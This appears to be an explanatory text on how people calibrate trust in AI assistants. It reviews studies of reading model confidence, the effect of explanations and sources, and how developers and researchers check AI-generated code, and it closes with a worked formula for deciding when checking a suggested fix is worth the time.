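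None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard for a better display to help. The engineer dealing with the timeout should still look at the query log, even with a detailed breakdown of the model's confidence in fix A.

### From the model's confidence to the reader's

People often have to judge a model's confidence from its explanation, which conveys only part of the model's information about whether its answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people how likely answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be right. When people read the models' usual explanations, their estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities, which the readers didn't see, reached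 0.75 to 0.78. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations, which typically had 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 with bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". This difference could be due to chance.

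Readers' confidence rose as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's token probability. In these trials, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than with the usual explanations.

But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had reason to doubt the model's.

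A list of fixes might make such doubts more useful, because an engineer who loses confidence in A can turn to B. Stating different levels of confidence for A, B and C adds almost no reading time, but a hedge on the wrong fix would mislead the engineer.

### Learning to correct stated confidence

People who use the same assistant repeatedly might learn how much to trust its stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the outcome. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

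| Stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence well. At first they accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong claims, and by the end only 19%. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In the group with reversed confidence, 44% of participants still had an accuracy of 60% or less in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

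The experiment made learning unusually easy. The confidence figures for right and wrong claims hardly overlapped, so their AUROC was above 0.99, far higher than in most of the language model tests described earlier. Participants also received accurate feedback after every round. With such feedback, an engineer could learn to discount inflated confidence figures, but this would not help them choose between fixes that all have the same figure.

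Feedback at work is also slower and less reliable. The 50 rounds took about nine minutes, while 50 timeouts might take years to occur. If fix C only seems to work, the engineer may learn to trust the wrong fix.

### Explanations and sources

When three fixes look equally good, a natural next step is to ask the assistant to explain each one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explanations by having 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers. These answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

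Explanations made participants more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did, and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Adding either one made participants more confident in their final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so this result depends on very few examples. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found, in a study of 604 people, that those who had watched a video of under five minutes presenting language models as machines were less likely to rely on inconsistent answers.

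In the trivia tournament, teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But features such as quotations also swayed players, even though they weren't the best predictors of whether the AI was right.

The engineer should therefore ask what evidence supports each fix, such as a line in the log or the part of the update that changed the query. A general explanation would probably make all three fixes more convincing. But people may not take the time to check the evidence. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI-assisted search in which participants rarely opened the links.

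### How people check in practice

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to check the results.

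Developers report more specific checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. To review an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the changes and 38% used automated tests. Only 21% asked another developer, and 12% asked another AI tool.

Checks were much less formal among scientists who write code. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts of a single task from 2025. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. These shares are lower partly because people described their checks in their own words, whereas Wu and colleagues offered a list of options. The scientists' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to which checks they reported,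 but was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't always check what the agent does while writing it, such as running commands or reading private files. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without a close look more often (70%) than those who did not (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

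Effort is a likely reason. About half of the developers found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents write. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Both surveys of programmers relied on volunteers' own accounts, so actual checking may be less thorough than reported.

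### Deciding how much to check

O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to work on the problem before seeing the advice. The engineer could do the same by writing down a suspected cause before opening the assistant. This step, a second opinion, a search for sources and a careful review all take extra effort every time, so the engineer needs a way to decide when a check is worthwhile.

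Let *w* be the chance that a fix is wrong, *d* the share of wrong fixes that a check catches, and *L* the time lost if a wrong fix goes unnoticed. The check may also make the engineer reject a share *r* of right fixes, at a cost of *M* each. It saves time on average if it takes less than

*w d L* − (1 − *w*) *r M*.

Suppose an unnoticed wrong fix costs two hours, and a review catches half of the wrong fixes. It also leads the engineer to reject one right fix in ten, which costs 30 minutes each time. For fix A, which has a 20% chance of being wrong, the review is worth

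0.20 × 0.5 × 120 − 0.80 × 0.1 × 30 = 9.6 minutes.

Reviewing C, which has a 95% chance of being wrong, is worth about 57 minutes. An engineer who believes that each of the three fixes has an 80% chance of working would spend at most ten minutes reviewing each one, which is reasonable for A but far too little for B or C.
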